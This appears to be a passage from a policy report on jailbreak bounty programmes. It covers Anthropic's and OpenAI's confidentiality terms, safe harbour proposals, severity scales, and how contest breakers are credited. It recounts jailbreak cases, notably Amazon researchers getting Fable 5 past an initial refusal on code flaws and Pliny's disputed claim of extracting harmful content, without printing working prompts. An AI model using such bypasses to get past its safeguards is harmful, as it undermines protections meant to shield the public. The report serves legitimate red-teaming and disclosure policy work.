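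The developer would also need a way to check that people had made an honest effort. The threshold for counting as active in Anthropic's prototype round would be too low, because someone could reach it in an hour. A short written record of the methods a person tried would be harder to fake, and it would show the developer which attacks its safeguards had resisted.

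## What confidentiality terms let participants say

A participant who wins the top reward in Anthropic's private bounty can say that Anthropic selected them to take part, but needs Anthropic's permission to say that they won, how much they earned or what they broke. OpenAI's published terms leave it unclear whether participants may say that they took part.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic lets participants disclose publicly that its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program exists and that they were selected for it. The programme already has a public help page. Being selected gives participants some credit because Anthropic screens applicants, but they can't disclose how they did, so someone who won $35,000 can say no more than someone who joined and never sent a prompt.

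Participants need Anthropic's express permission to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. They also need it to disclose the test questions, the identities of other participants, or details of the safeguards or models. The same rule covers "any other information related to the Program", apart from the two permitted facts.

This last item is by far the broadest. The others don't mention rewards, grades or hours of work, so it is probably the one that bars a winner from announcing a prize. Read literally, it also bars participants from repeating the $35,000 maximum that Anthropic advertises on its website. Confidentiality agreements usually exempt information already public, and the contract that participants sign may do so too, but the published terms don't.

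The restrictions also cover private conversations. Anthropic lists what participants may "publicly disclose", but leaves out the word "publicly" when it lists what they may not disclose. Telling a supervisor or prospective employer about a jailbreak in confidence would therefore need permission, just as a blog post would. Anthropic doesn't say when these duties end, how to ask for permission, or how quickly it will answer.

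The rule on jailbreaks is awkward when a method also works on another company's model, as many attacks in Gray Swan's injection contest did. The breaker would need Anthropic's consent to warn that company, because the warning would disclose the jailbreak outside the programme. By contrast, under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for software flaws, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. That policy excludes red-teaming of Anthropic's models.

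### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI (2025) put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" from its first biology bounty, in July 2025, under NDA. It used the same sentence for its GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties. "Completions" are the model's answers, "findings" presumably includes the conclusion that a universal jailbreak exists, and "communications" would cover the email telling a participant that they had won.

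OpenAI doesn't publish a list of what participants may say. A participant might reasonably think they could mention taking part, since that isn't a prompt, a completion or a finding, but a cautious one would ask first. In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI also required collaborators to sign a confidentiality agreement, so a participant couldn't have an unsigned partner publish the results.

For the permanent programme that began in July 2026, OpenAI says only that accepted applicants will sign an NDA. The NDA may well cover the same four things, but applicants can't tell from the announcement. They also can't avoid it by submitting a jailbreak to OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, because that programme excludes jailbreaks (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026).

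### Who may use the submitted work

Participants need permission to disclose their jailbreaks, but Anthropic can use, share and publish them indefinitely. Its data clause covers everything participants submit to its "products and services", which probably includes every prompt to the test model as well as their reports. Anthropic may use this material for safety research, model development and "related purposes".

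The published terms don't transfer the copyright in a participant's text to Anthropic, but the copyright is of little use to a participant who can't show the text to anyone. The clause also doesn't require Anthropic to credit anyone. Anthropic could print a participant's jailbreak in a research paper without naming them, and under the published terms the participant would still need permission to say who wrote it.

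The terms are more generous for ordinary security flaws. In its public security bounty, Anthropic takes full rights to use a report for a much narrower purpose, "to address any vulnerabilities". It also promises to credit researchers by name, if they agree, in any public disclosure it makes. The jailbreak terms don't promise this. Anthropic could credit a person without describing what they did, so biological risk doesn't explain this omission.

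OpenAI's published terms for its biology bounties don't mention what the company may do with submissions.

### A winner's CV, talk and doctoral application

Suppose a breaker wins the top reward and the developer then fixes the weakness. She wants to put the result on her CV, propose a conference talk and apply for a doctorate. The table applies Anthropic's current published terms and the terms of OpenAI's 2025 and GPT-5.5 rounds to her case.

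| What she wants to write | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CV: "Selected participant" in the bounty | Allowed | Unclear |
| CV: "Won the top reward" | Needs consent | Unclear, but probably needs consent |
| CV: "Found a universal jailbreak in a leading model's biological safeguards" | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Talk: how jailbreak bounties work, using only their public rules | Unclear, but probably allowed | Probably allowed |
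| Talk: a case study of the weakness, now fixed | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Talk: a method she developed before joining and later submitted | Unclear | Unclear |
| Doctoral application: "I want to study how to measure the strength of safeguards" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doctoral application: "I spent three months testing one developer's classifiers" | Needs consent | Unclear |
| Doctoral application: a fellow participant as referee, introduced as such | Needs consent | Unclear |

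The full contracts could settle several of the unclear cases. Permission to give the talk about public rules depends on whether the contract exempts public information. The earlier method is a harder case, because she may have developed it on an open-weight model without the company's help. Once she submits it, though, it is also a jailbreak in the programme, so a careful participant would ask about this before submitting.

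Leaving the company's name off a CV doesn't help participants much. Anthropic's ban covers information about the programme whether or not they name the company, and a reader could easily connect an anonymous "leading model" with the bounty listed on the same CV.

The permitted line on her CV is accurate, but an admissions committee would learn very little from it. They could look up the programme and see that it pays up to $35,000, but not whether she earned anything. She also can't send them the work, even in confidence.

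Her best option is to ask Anthropic to approve exact wording, such as "won the top reward in 2026 for a universal jailbreak, since fixed". Anthropic could also write her a reference, since the restrictions apply to participants and Anthropic can waive them. Neither would reveal how the jailbreak worked. But either would be a favour from the company, and she would need it before the application deadline.

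### Which secrets the danger justifies

A successful report to either biology bounty contains detailed answers to questions about biological threats. These answers should stay secret permanently, because fixing the model doesn't make them less dangerous.

The questions also need protection. They show which steps the developer considers most important for an attacker, and a leak would make the test less useful because later applicants could tailor their attacks to it. Retiring a question removes the second problem. Anthropic has given later participants old questions and marking schemes to practise on, so it can evidently relax confidentiality within a vetted group. But the old questions may still be too revealing to publish.

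The case for keeping an unfixed jailbreak secret is the same as for an unfixed software flaw, because publication would let other people use it. The case is weaker once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, but the fix may block only the reported version, so a small change could make the technique work again. It might also still work on an older model or a competitor's. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the method secret for longer than it would a patched software bug.

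These reasons don't explain why a breaker can't say that they found a universal jailbreak in a certain year and that Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic's researchers have published more than this, including how many hours the finders needed. If Anthropic can safely publish those details, a participant could probably do the same for their own work.

The confidentiality rules about safeguards and models make the most sense in the side programmes, where participants may see classifiers that Anthropic hasn't released. In the standing bounty, participants attack the same model and classifiers that the public uses, so naming the model would reveal little.

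Participants may have good reasons to keep their identities private. For example, criminals might approach someone known for breaking biological safeguards. This justifies letting each person decide whether to be named. But under Anthropic's rule, two participants who worked together and both wanted public credit would still need the company's permission to name each other.

Secrecy about the award is the hardest to justify. News of a win could encourage attackers by showing that a universal jailbreak is possible, but that is only a reason to delay the announcement until the developer has fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic named all five paid participants after its 2025 public demo, even though it planned to deploy similar filters.

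Companies also have commercial reasons to control the news. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, says that companies trust bounty platforms to spare them unpleasant surprises from researchers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites this as a reason for its NDA, but a ban on announcing awards prevents that kind of surprise.

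A blanket ban helps prevent mistaken disclosures, which the developer can't undo. A breaker with no training in biology may not know which detail of an answer is dangerous. Making everyone ask first is reasonable if the developer approves harmless requests, but neither company publishes how often it approves them.

The ban also makes developers' claims about their safeguards harder to check. If Anthropic announces that a round produced no universal jailbreak, a participant who believes their rejected submission was one can't say so publicly. Anthropic has published successful attacks as well as failures, and there is no sign that it has misreported a round, but readers have to trust its account of the results. The published terms also contain no exception for reports to a government body such as AISI, although whistleblower laws may provide one in some countries.

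### Alternatives to a blanket ban

A time-limited embargo is common in software security. The finder tells the developer first, waits for an agreed period, and may then publish. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this practice to flaws in AI models, and gives 90 days as the usual period. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets itself a shorter limit in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It will generally not delay publication of a security vulnerability in a public system for more than 60 days after telling the developer, unless both agree to an extension and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities.

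Someone who reported a jailbreak on 1 March could publish on 30 April under Transluce's limit, or on 30 May under a 90-day embargo. Anthropic's policy for software flaws has no such deadline. Researchers must wait for the company's written notice, so a slow reply could delay publication indefinitely.

A deadline alone would be too risky for biological jailbreaks, since some may have no fix after 60 days or even a year. Transluce therefore makes exceptions. It may withhold anything that would foreseeably do more harm than good, including details that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and give the developer a fuller account than the public gets. It may also hold back some exact prompts so that it can test later whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

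Under the same approach, a winner could publish a redacted report. She could give the model, the date, the general type of harm, the number of questions answered and the status of the fix, but leave out the method, the questions and the answers. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the result, so they would have less reason to trust the report than a full paper. A short confirmation from the developer would partly make up for this.

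Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for evaluations where a binding agreement, such as an NDA, prevents normal disclosure. In those cases, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement permits. An individual breaker probably has even less power to negotiate than Transluce does.

The simplest alternative is for the developer to ask each winner whether they want public credit and, once it has fixed the weakness, publish the name, date and reward for those who agree. The developer doesn't have to judge which technical details are safe to publish. Anthropic already promises to credit people who report software flaws, so it would only have to extend that practice.

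Public arenas avoid much of the problem because anyone can see the results. Gray Swan's private arenas are more like the bounties because they use NDAs. Kahn reports that Gray Swan vets the participants in these arenas and sometimes has them work on models without guardrails. Even so, a breaker may have less to show for this work than for a public contest open to beginners.

### Safe harbour

A company may punish breakers who work outside a bounty just for testing its model. Developers' terms of service generally forbid seeking harmful content, even to test a safeguard. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith within stated rules.

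Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore the accounts of good-faith researchers it wrongly suspends. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, they suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve people in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

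Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person had done. Someone who published a dangerous method without warning the developer would have broken the rules and lost the protection, so the company could still act against them. This works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but is harder to apply to account suspensions, because the company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who is asking about pathogens. Advance approval helps, but it also brings back some of the gatekeeping that the safe harbour was meant to reduce.

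Two American laws create most of the legal risk that Longpre and colleagues discuss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and companies have used it against security researchers. A section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them to sue people who get around technical protections. When OpenAI tried to have part of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit dismissed, it described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT as hacking. In neither example did a developer sue someone over a jailbreak, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated.

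A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, and explicitly includes attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. HackerOne advises companies not to decide on their own whether someone acted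 in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes.

Anthropic promises in its security policy not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but reserves the right to decide alone whether they have. Longpre and colleagues criticised this kind of clause at Anthropic and Meta because a company could use it to punish research it disliked. HackerOne marked Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme as protected by the standard safe harbour, but in the programme's text Anthropic kept its sole right to judge good faith, so a researcher in a dispute would have had to guess which rule applied. In HackerOne's policy record for Anthropic's current public bounty, the two safe harbour entries are blank, so the record doesn't show whether Anthropic has adopted either.

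OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Klyman, Longpre and colleagues report that it now covers research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic research on model safety. They still found its scope ambiguous and concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They want lawmakers to require safe harbours if companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

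Participants in Anthropic's private bounty are safer than outsiders while they use their special copy of the model, but their permission may not cover the same prompts on an ordinary account. A safe harbour would probably not free them to publish, because the NDA is a separate agreement from the terms of service. Participants get authorised access and a chance of a reward, but can say little about their work. People who break safeguards outside the programme have signed no NDA, but they may lose their accounts and can't count on payment.

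### Evidence of harm to careers

The best-documented harm is loss of access. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its system copied existing images. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees. Longpre and colleagues withheld details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check them.

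The evidence for other harms comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. Some people delayed their work, chose less sensitive topics or shared findings only with close contacts. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Longpre and colleagues call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out anyone too worried about legal trouble to start, so the discussions may understate how many people the rules deter.

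Neither the paper nor Klyman and colleagues' later brief measures how a jailbreak bounty's NDA affects a career. The paper appeared five months before Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks. The idea that a winner might lose a job or a doctoral place is an inference from the terms. It is most plausible for someone with no other public work and much less plausible for a researcher with published papers. A bounty could even help a career overall, through contacts at the company or money that pays for a few months of publishable research.

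Only the developers know who has won in private, so they are in the best position to survey past participants about opportunities they lost or gained. They could also publish how many people have asked for permission to disclose something, how long those people waited and how many requests the company refused. If Anthropic and OpenAI almost always grant permission within a few days, the restrictions probably do much less harm than their wording suggests.

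## Breakers who publish outside the programmes

Breakers who never join a programme sign no NDA, so they can announce a jailbreak on the day they find it. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed online that he had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic denied that he had jailbroken its safety systems. Researchers at Amazon also wrote a report about the model that month, which hardly any outsiders have read. The US government responded to that report with export controls, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks.

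### Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. That day it also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Soon afterwards Pliny wrote on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have extracted useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. He posted several screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

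Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The first group may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that answers when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, but Anthropic didn't say which model had written them. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The extracted system prompt had little value because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

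The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that Pliny had got the model to keep answering despite its refusals, but said that a true jailbreak must also bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Yet Anthropic lists refusal training among Fable 5's defences, so Pliny probably did jailbreak one layer in the ordinary sense of the word. Screenshots can't show whether he ever beat the classifiers, which work separately from the model, because they don't prove which model wrote an answer.

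### The Amazon report and the suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not detail the national security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government, and it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers.

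Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and runs the security company Luta Security, has given the fullest public account of that report. Anthropic had shown it to her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with known flaws and on new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused their first request, but they found a way to get it to work on the flaws. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches through several manual steps.

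CyberScoop reported that the administration was alarmed by Amazon's findings and by another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. Officials reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do it, foreign adversaries could too. The other researcher may well have been Pliny, in which case his post contributed to the controls. But Anthropic mentions only the Amazon report in its account of the order.

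Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other company officials argued to the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple, would work on other models and showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the commerce secretary to lift the controls. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

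### How serious the Amazon finding was

Anthropic considered the finding minor throughout, but it changed its description. On 12 June it wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had given the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight had completed it.

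Anthropic also argued that its filters have a deliberate safety margin, meaning they block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work that fell inside the margin. A jailbreak of this kind shows that the filter failed to block a request, but not that an attacker could get seriously harmful help.

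Moussouris agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Anthropic had picked her as a reviewer, and she had earlier spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. But she had read the report, and by her account she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. Techzine also called the jailbreak "'minor' at most" in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

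But if weaker models could find all the flaws in Amazon's test, the test was too easy to show whether the method would unlock abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, which is a fair description of the results but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have done with it on harder targets. The government may have had this worry, or it may have misread the report, as Moussouris believes. The government gave no reasons in its letter that would help to decide between these explanations.

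Moussouris also warned that nobody could block this behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She was partly right, because Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Some of that increase may have been temporary. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

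### What each route earned

| | Pliny's public post | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No known reward from Anthropic | No known reward from Anthropic |
| Public name | Wide attention under his pseudonym | Anthropic named the company but not the researchers |
| Influence on the safeguard | None that Anthropic has acknowledged | A new classifier for the reported technique |
| Legal exposure | No known permission to test, and no reported lawsuit | Unclear, but probably low |

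Neither route seems to have paid directly for jailbreaks, though Amazon presumably paid its researchers a salary and Pliny's publicity may bring him work.

Pliny gained the most attention. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the well-known security blog Schneier on Security, stated as fact that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", and a reader credited Pliny in the comments. So at least some people accepted his claim even though Anthropic disputed it. He didn't need an employer, a contract or a developer's approval for this recognition. But nobody independent has verified the result, so the recognition is poor evidence of what he achieved.

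The Amazon researchers had far more influence and got almost no personal recognition. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon didn't confirm that it had done the testing and said only that it regularly consults the government. The press instead kept naming Moussouris, who had reviewed the work. Techzine suggests that the affair also alarmed OpenAI enough to release GPT-5.6 in stages. If so, the report affected two companies' models, but its writers still can't easily claim public credit for it.

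Legal risk is harder to compare. Amazon was a partner in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive use of Mythos, and helped draft the severity scale that followed, so Anthropic seemed unlikely to sue it. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had authorised these tests. An independent breaker on an ordinary account usually has no safe harbour. Monitoring also became closer with Fable 5, as Anthropic keeps customers' data from the model for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. It could use that data to trace a public claim back to an account, though SecurityWeek mentions no action against Pliny.

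Research organisations can also publish tests of safeguards under their own names. FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute, ran the same attacks on four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. The jailbreaks covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons. Readers learn much more from a comparison like this than from one person's screenshots, and other researchers can cite it. Running the tests takes an institution's staff and money, which most individual breakers don't have.

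### How Anthropic's draft scale works

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly a dispute about severity. Anthropic worked on its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale gives a jailbreak a mark on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain (G)** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top mark of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
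- **Breadth (B)** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization (W)** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the method would need to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability (D)** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The provisional level depends on the total, G + B + W + D, but if G is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. The levels run up to CJS-4, and Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

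Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how much depends on the first axis. G would have been high for a jailbreak that uncovered the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could. B would have been 0 if the method worked on nothing else, and D would also have been 0 if the breaker told only Anthropic. The total might then have understated the danger, but Anthropic could have raised the level. Its listed reasons for doing so include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method that found it is narrow or unreliable.

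Today the same jailbreak has a G of 0, so it rates CJS-0 even if the method is public and requires no skill. Ratings on this scale can change over time, so they mean little without a date.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also rate CJS-0, because the other models Anthropic tested could do the same things. Pliny's would too, if his answers contained only public information. This is convenient for Anthropic, which had just had to withdraw two models over a finding it considered minor. But the principle is reasonable, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. Without this principle, the scale would rate many harmless jailbreaks as severe.

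### Why a quiet report can score lower

A jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability if the method is public and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If two breakers find the same serious jailbreak and only one publishes it, their totals can differ by the full discoverability mark. The level can differ too if the totals are close enough to a boundary. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks.

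The scale is a sensible measure of risk. Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how to respond to jailbreaks, and promises to start on preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe ones.

The level would often be a backwards measure of a breaker's achievement. Someone who spends months on a method nobody else could have found gets 0 for discoverability, as a discreet reporter does, while someone who stumbles on an obvious trick gets full marks. If a reward or a reputation depended on the level, skilled breakers would lose out as well as discreet ones. A breaker could also raise a finding's score by publishing it, which the developer doesn't want.

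Anthropic could correct for this by raising the level of a confidential finding, but the reasons it lists for doing so all concern danger, not the quality of the work. The list isn't exhaustive, so Anthropic might make exceptions, but a breaker couldn't count on one.

This matters more if people use the scale to judge breakers. Anthropic hasn't proposed that, but people tend to use whatever ratings exist. According to El lado del mal, the scale should make it easier to compare the real impact of jailbreaks in research papers, many of which test their methods only against standard lists of forbidden prompts. Security researchers can put a software flaw's severity rating on a CV, and breakers may well want to do the same with jailbreaks.

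### Whether the cyber jailbreak programme pays

On 30 June, Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 and a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model. There is no public evidence that the programme pays. Anthropic invites researchers to submit potential jailbreaks "for our review" but mentions no reward and no rules on what they may disclose afterwards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes the programme in the same way and doesn't mention payment either.

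El lado del mal does call it a bug bounty, and explains that researchers use such platforms to report flaws and receive rewards. But it gives no amount, and the label may rest on an assumption that programmes on HackerOne pay, but many don't. Companies also use the platform for vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually accept reports without paying for them. Anthropic ran one there for ordinary security flaws before moving those reports to its bounty. The paid bounty for universal jailbreaks is a separate programme with its own terms, so its $35,000 maximum doesn't indicate what a cyber jailbreak might earn.

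The missing disclosure terms matter as much as the missing price. A breaker who submits a cyber jailbreak may be giving up the chance to announce it, as participants in the private biology bounty do, or may be free to publish once Anthropic has fixed it. Anyone who wants credit has reason to ask about the terms before submitting. So does anyone who wants legal protection, because demonstrating a cyber jailbreak means getting Fable 5 to do something its safeguards are supposed to block.

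### A shared scale for the industry

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the scale strikingly similar to Anthropic's but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

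The Forum also uses four marks, each from 0 to 3. A method that anyone can look up still gets a 3 for ease of discovery, while one that takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure to find gets a 0. Tom's Hardware doesn't list confidential reporting among the reasons for a 0, so it may no longer lower a score by itself.

The Forum's more useful change for breakers is to group the marks into severity, which covers what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, and likelihood, which covers how easily someone could find and use it. Publishing a method raises only the likelihood part. If developers told breakers both results, someone who reported a jailbreak in confidence could cite its severity alone and lose nothing by keeping the method secret.

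## Whether cash and rank can replace publishable credit

A severity rating measures how dangerous a jailbreak is. Someone deciding whether to hire or admit its finder needs to know other things, such as whether that person understood why it worked and could find another. Money and a high rank provide some of this information, but whether they provide enough depends mostly on who is deciding and what else they can see.

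### Five functions of publishable credit

A published finding names the person who did the work, lets other people check it, and shows what the person understood as well as what they broke. It also lasts, and later researchers can cite it. Other rewards, such as cash and rank, can do some of these things, but not all.

| Function | Payment | Leaderboard place | Named acknowledgement | Authored paper |
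|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the person | No: the payer knows who won, but readers don't | Partly: many breakers use a screen name | Yes | Yes |
| Lets others check the work | No: a payment leaves nothing to examine | Partly: anyone can look up the rank, but not the attacks behind it | Partly: readers can confirm the thanks, but seldom the work | Mostly: readers can examine the methods and data, unless the authors hold back dangerous details |
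| Shows what the person understood | No: a developer may pay for a method that its finder can't explain | No: a count of breaks contains no explanations | Rarely: most give only a name and a word of thanks | Yes, though a long author list can hide who understood what |
| Lasts | No: any record usually stays private | Partly: it depends on the platform | Usually: as long as the document it appears in | Yes: archives and libraries keep copies |
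| Gives others something to cite | No | Weakly: a citation supports the rank and nothing more | Weakly: a citation of the document credits its authors | Yes |

A payment would be a better substitute for publishable credit if the developer announced it. A public award of $35,000 would show that a company with its own experts thought the finding was worth that much. Readers would still have to trust the company's judgement, but they often trust prize judges in other fields in the same way.

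One advantage of ranks over papers is that readers can compare two breakers directly, because everyone on a leaderboard faced the same targets under the same rules. It is hard to compare two co-authors of a ten-author paper this way.

A breaker with a large payment, a high rank and a line of thanks still has nothing that shows what they understood. A bigger prize or a higher rank wouldn't change that, because neither contains an explanation.

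### Who becomes an author when a contest becomes a paper

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which people tried to make language models ignore their instructions, is the clearest case of competitors becoming authors. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts. Prizes totaled $37,500. First place won $5,000, a hat, and $7,000 in credits from sponsors.

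The paper has ten authors, and a footnote marks four of them as competition winners: Svetlina Anati, Valen Tagliabue, Anson Liu Kost and Christopher Carnahan. The main text doesn't explain how they qualified for authorship. The organisers asked the top three teams to describe their strategies and printed the statements in the appendices, so some winners may have earned authorship partly by writing them. If they qualified mainly by rank, authorship was in effect another prize, which about one in 700 competitors received.

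Schulhoff and colleagues also thank Aayush Gupta and Jacques Marais for each discovering a type of attack, and Alex Volkov for a defence. Such specific thanks are much more useful than ordinary ones because readers can look up the discovery in the paper. The contest gave more points for shorter prompts and harder challenges, so a team could win by refining known methods. Discovering a new type of attack arguably adds more to a research paper than winning does, yet the winners became authors while the discoverers were only acknowledged. That may be unfair, though the winners may have done other work on the paper that justified authorship.

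Anthropic's first paper on constitutional classifiers lists more than 40 authors and identifies none of them as a participant in the bounty. In it, Sharma and colleagues thank ten people by name for feedback and discussion, but thank the red-teamers only as a group. The external red-teaming paragraph of their contribution statement names the people who built parts of the system, supported the bounty, reviewed the reports and analysed the results, but nobody who submitted a report.

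Some of the other authors qualified through feedback, technical discussions or brainstorming, and a breaker whose report exposed a weakness probably contributed as much. But authors usually share responsibility for a paper's claims, which would have been difficult for a bounty participant who had seen the system only from outside.

Three staff members of Haize Labs, an outside AI security company that tested prototypes of the system, did become authors. Sharma and colleagues credit them with helping to write the paper, which is a normal academic condition for authorship. Bounty participants could have met that condition too if someone had invited them to help write.

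In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI by name for red-teaming. Both papers name organisations that tested the safeguards, but not the individuals who took part in the bounty.

Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge led to a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* has 15 authors, mainly from Gray Swan and AISI. The paper doesn't identify any of them as a competitor, though some may have competed in earlier arenas. It reprints several competitors' attacks under labels such as "Attacker 1".

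| Paper | People who attacked | Authors | Breakers among the authors | Credit for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff and colleagues | Over 2,800 | 10 | Four competition winners | Named thanks for the discovery of two types of attack |
| Sharma and colleagues | 183 active participants | More than 40 | None identified from the bounty; three from a company that tested prototypes | Collective thanks to participants |
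| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 | 15 | None identified | No acknowledgements section in the July 2025 version |

Part of the difference comes from the danger of the material. HackAPrompt asked competitors to make a model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key, and the organisers told sponsors in advance that they would release the data openly, without giving companies private access first. Anthropic could not have openly released answers about chemical and biological weapons, although it could still have named the participants who agreed to be named.

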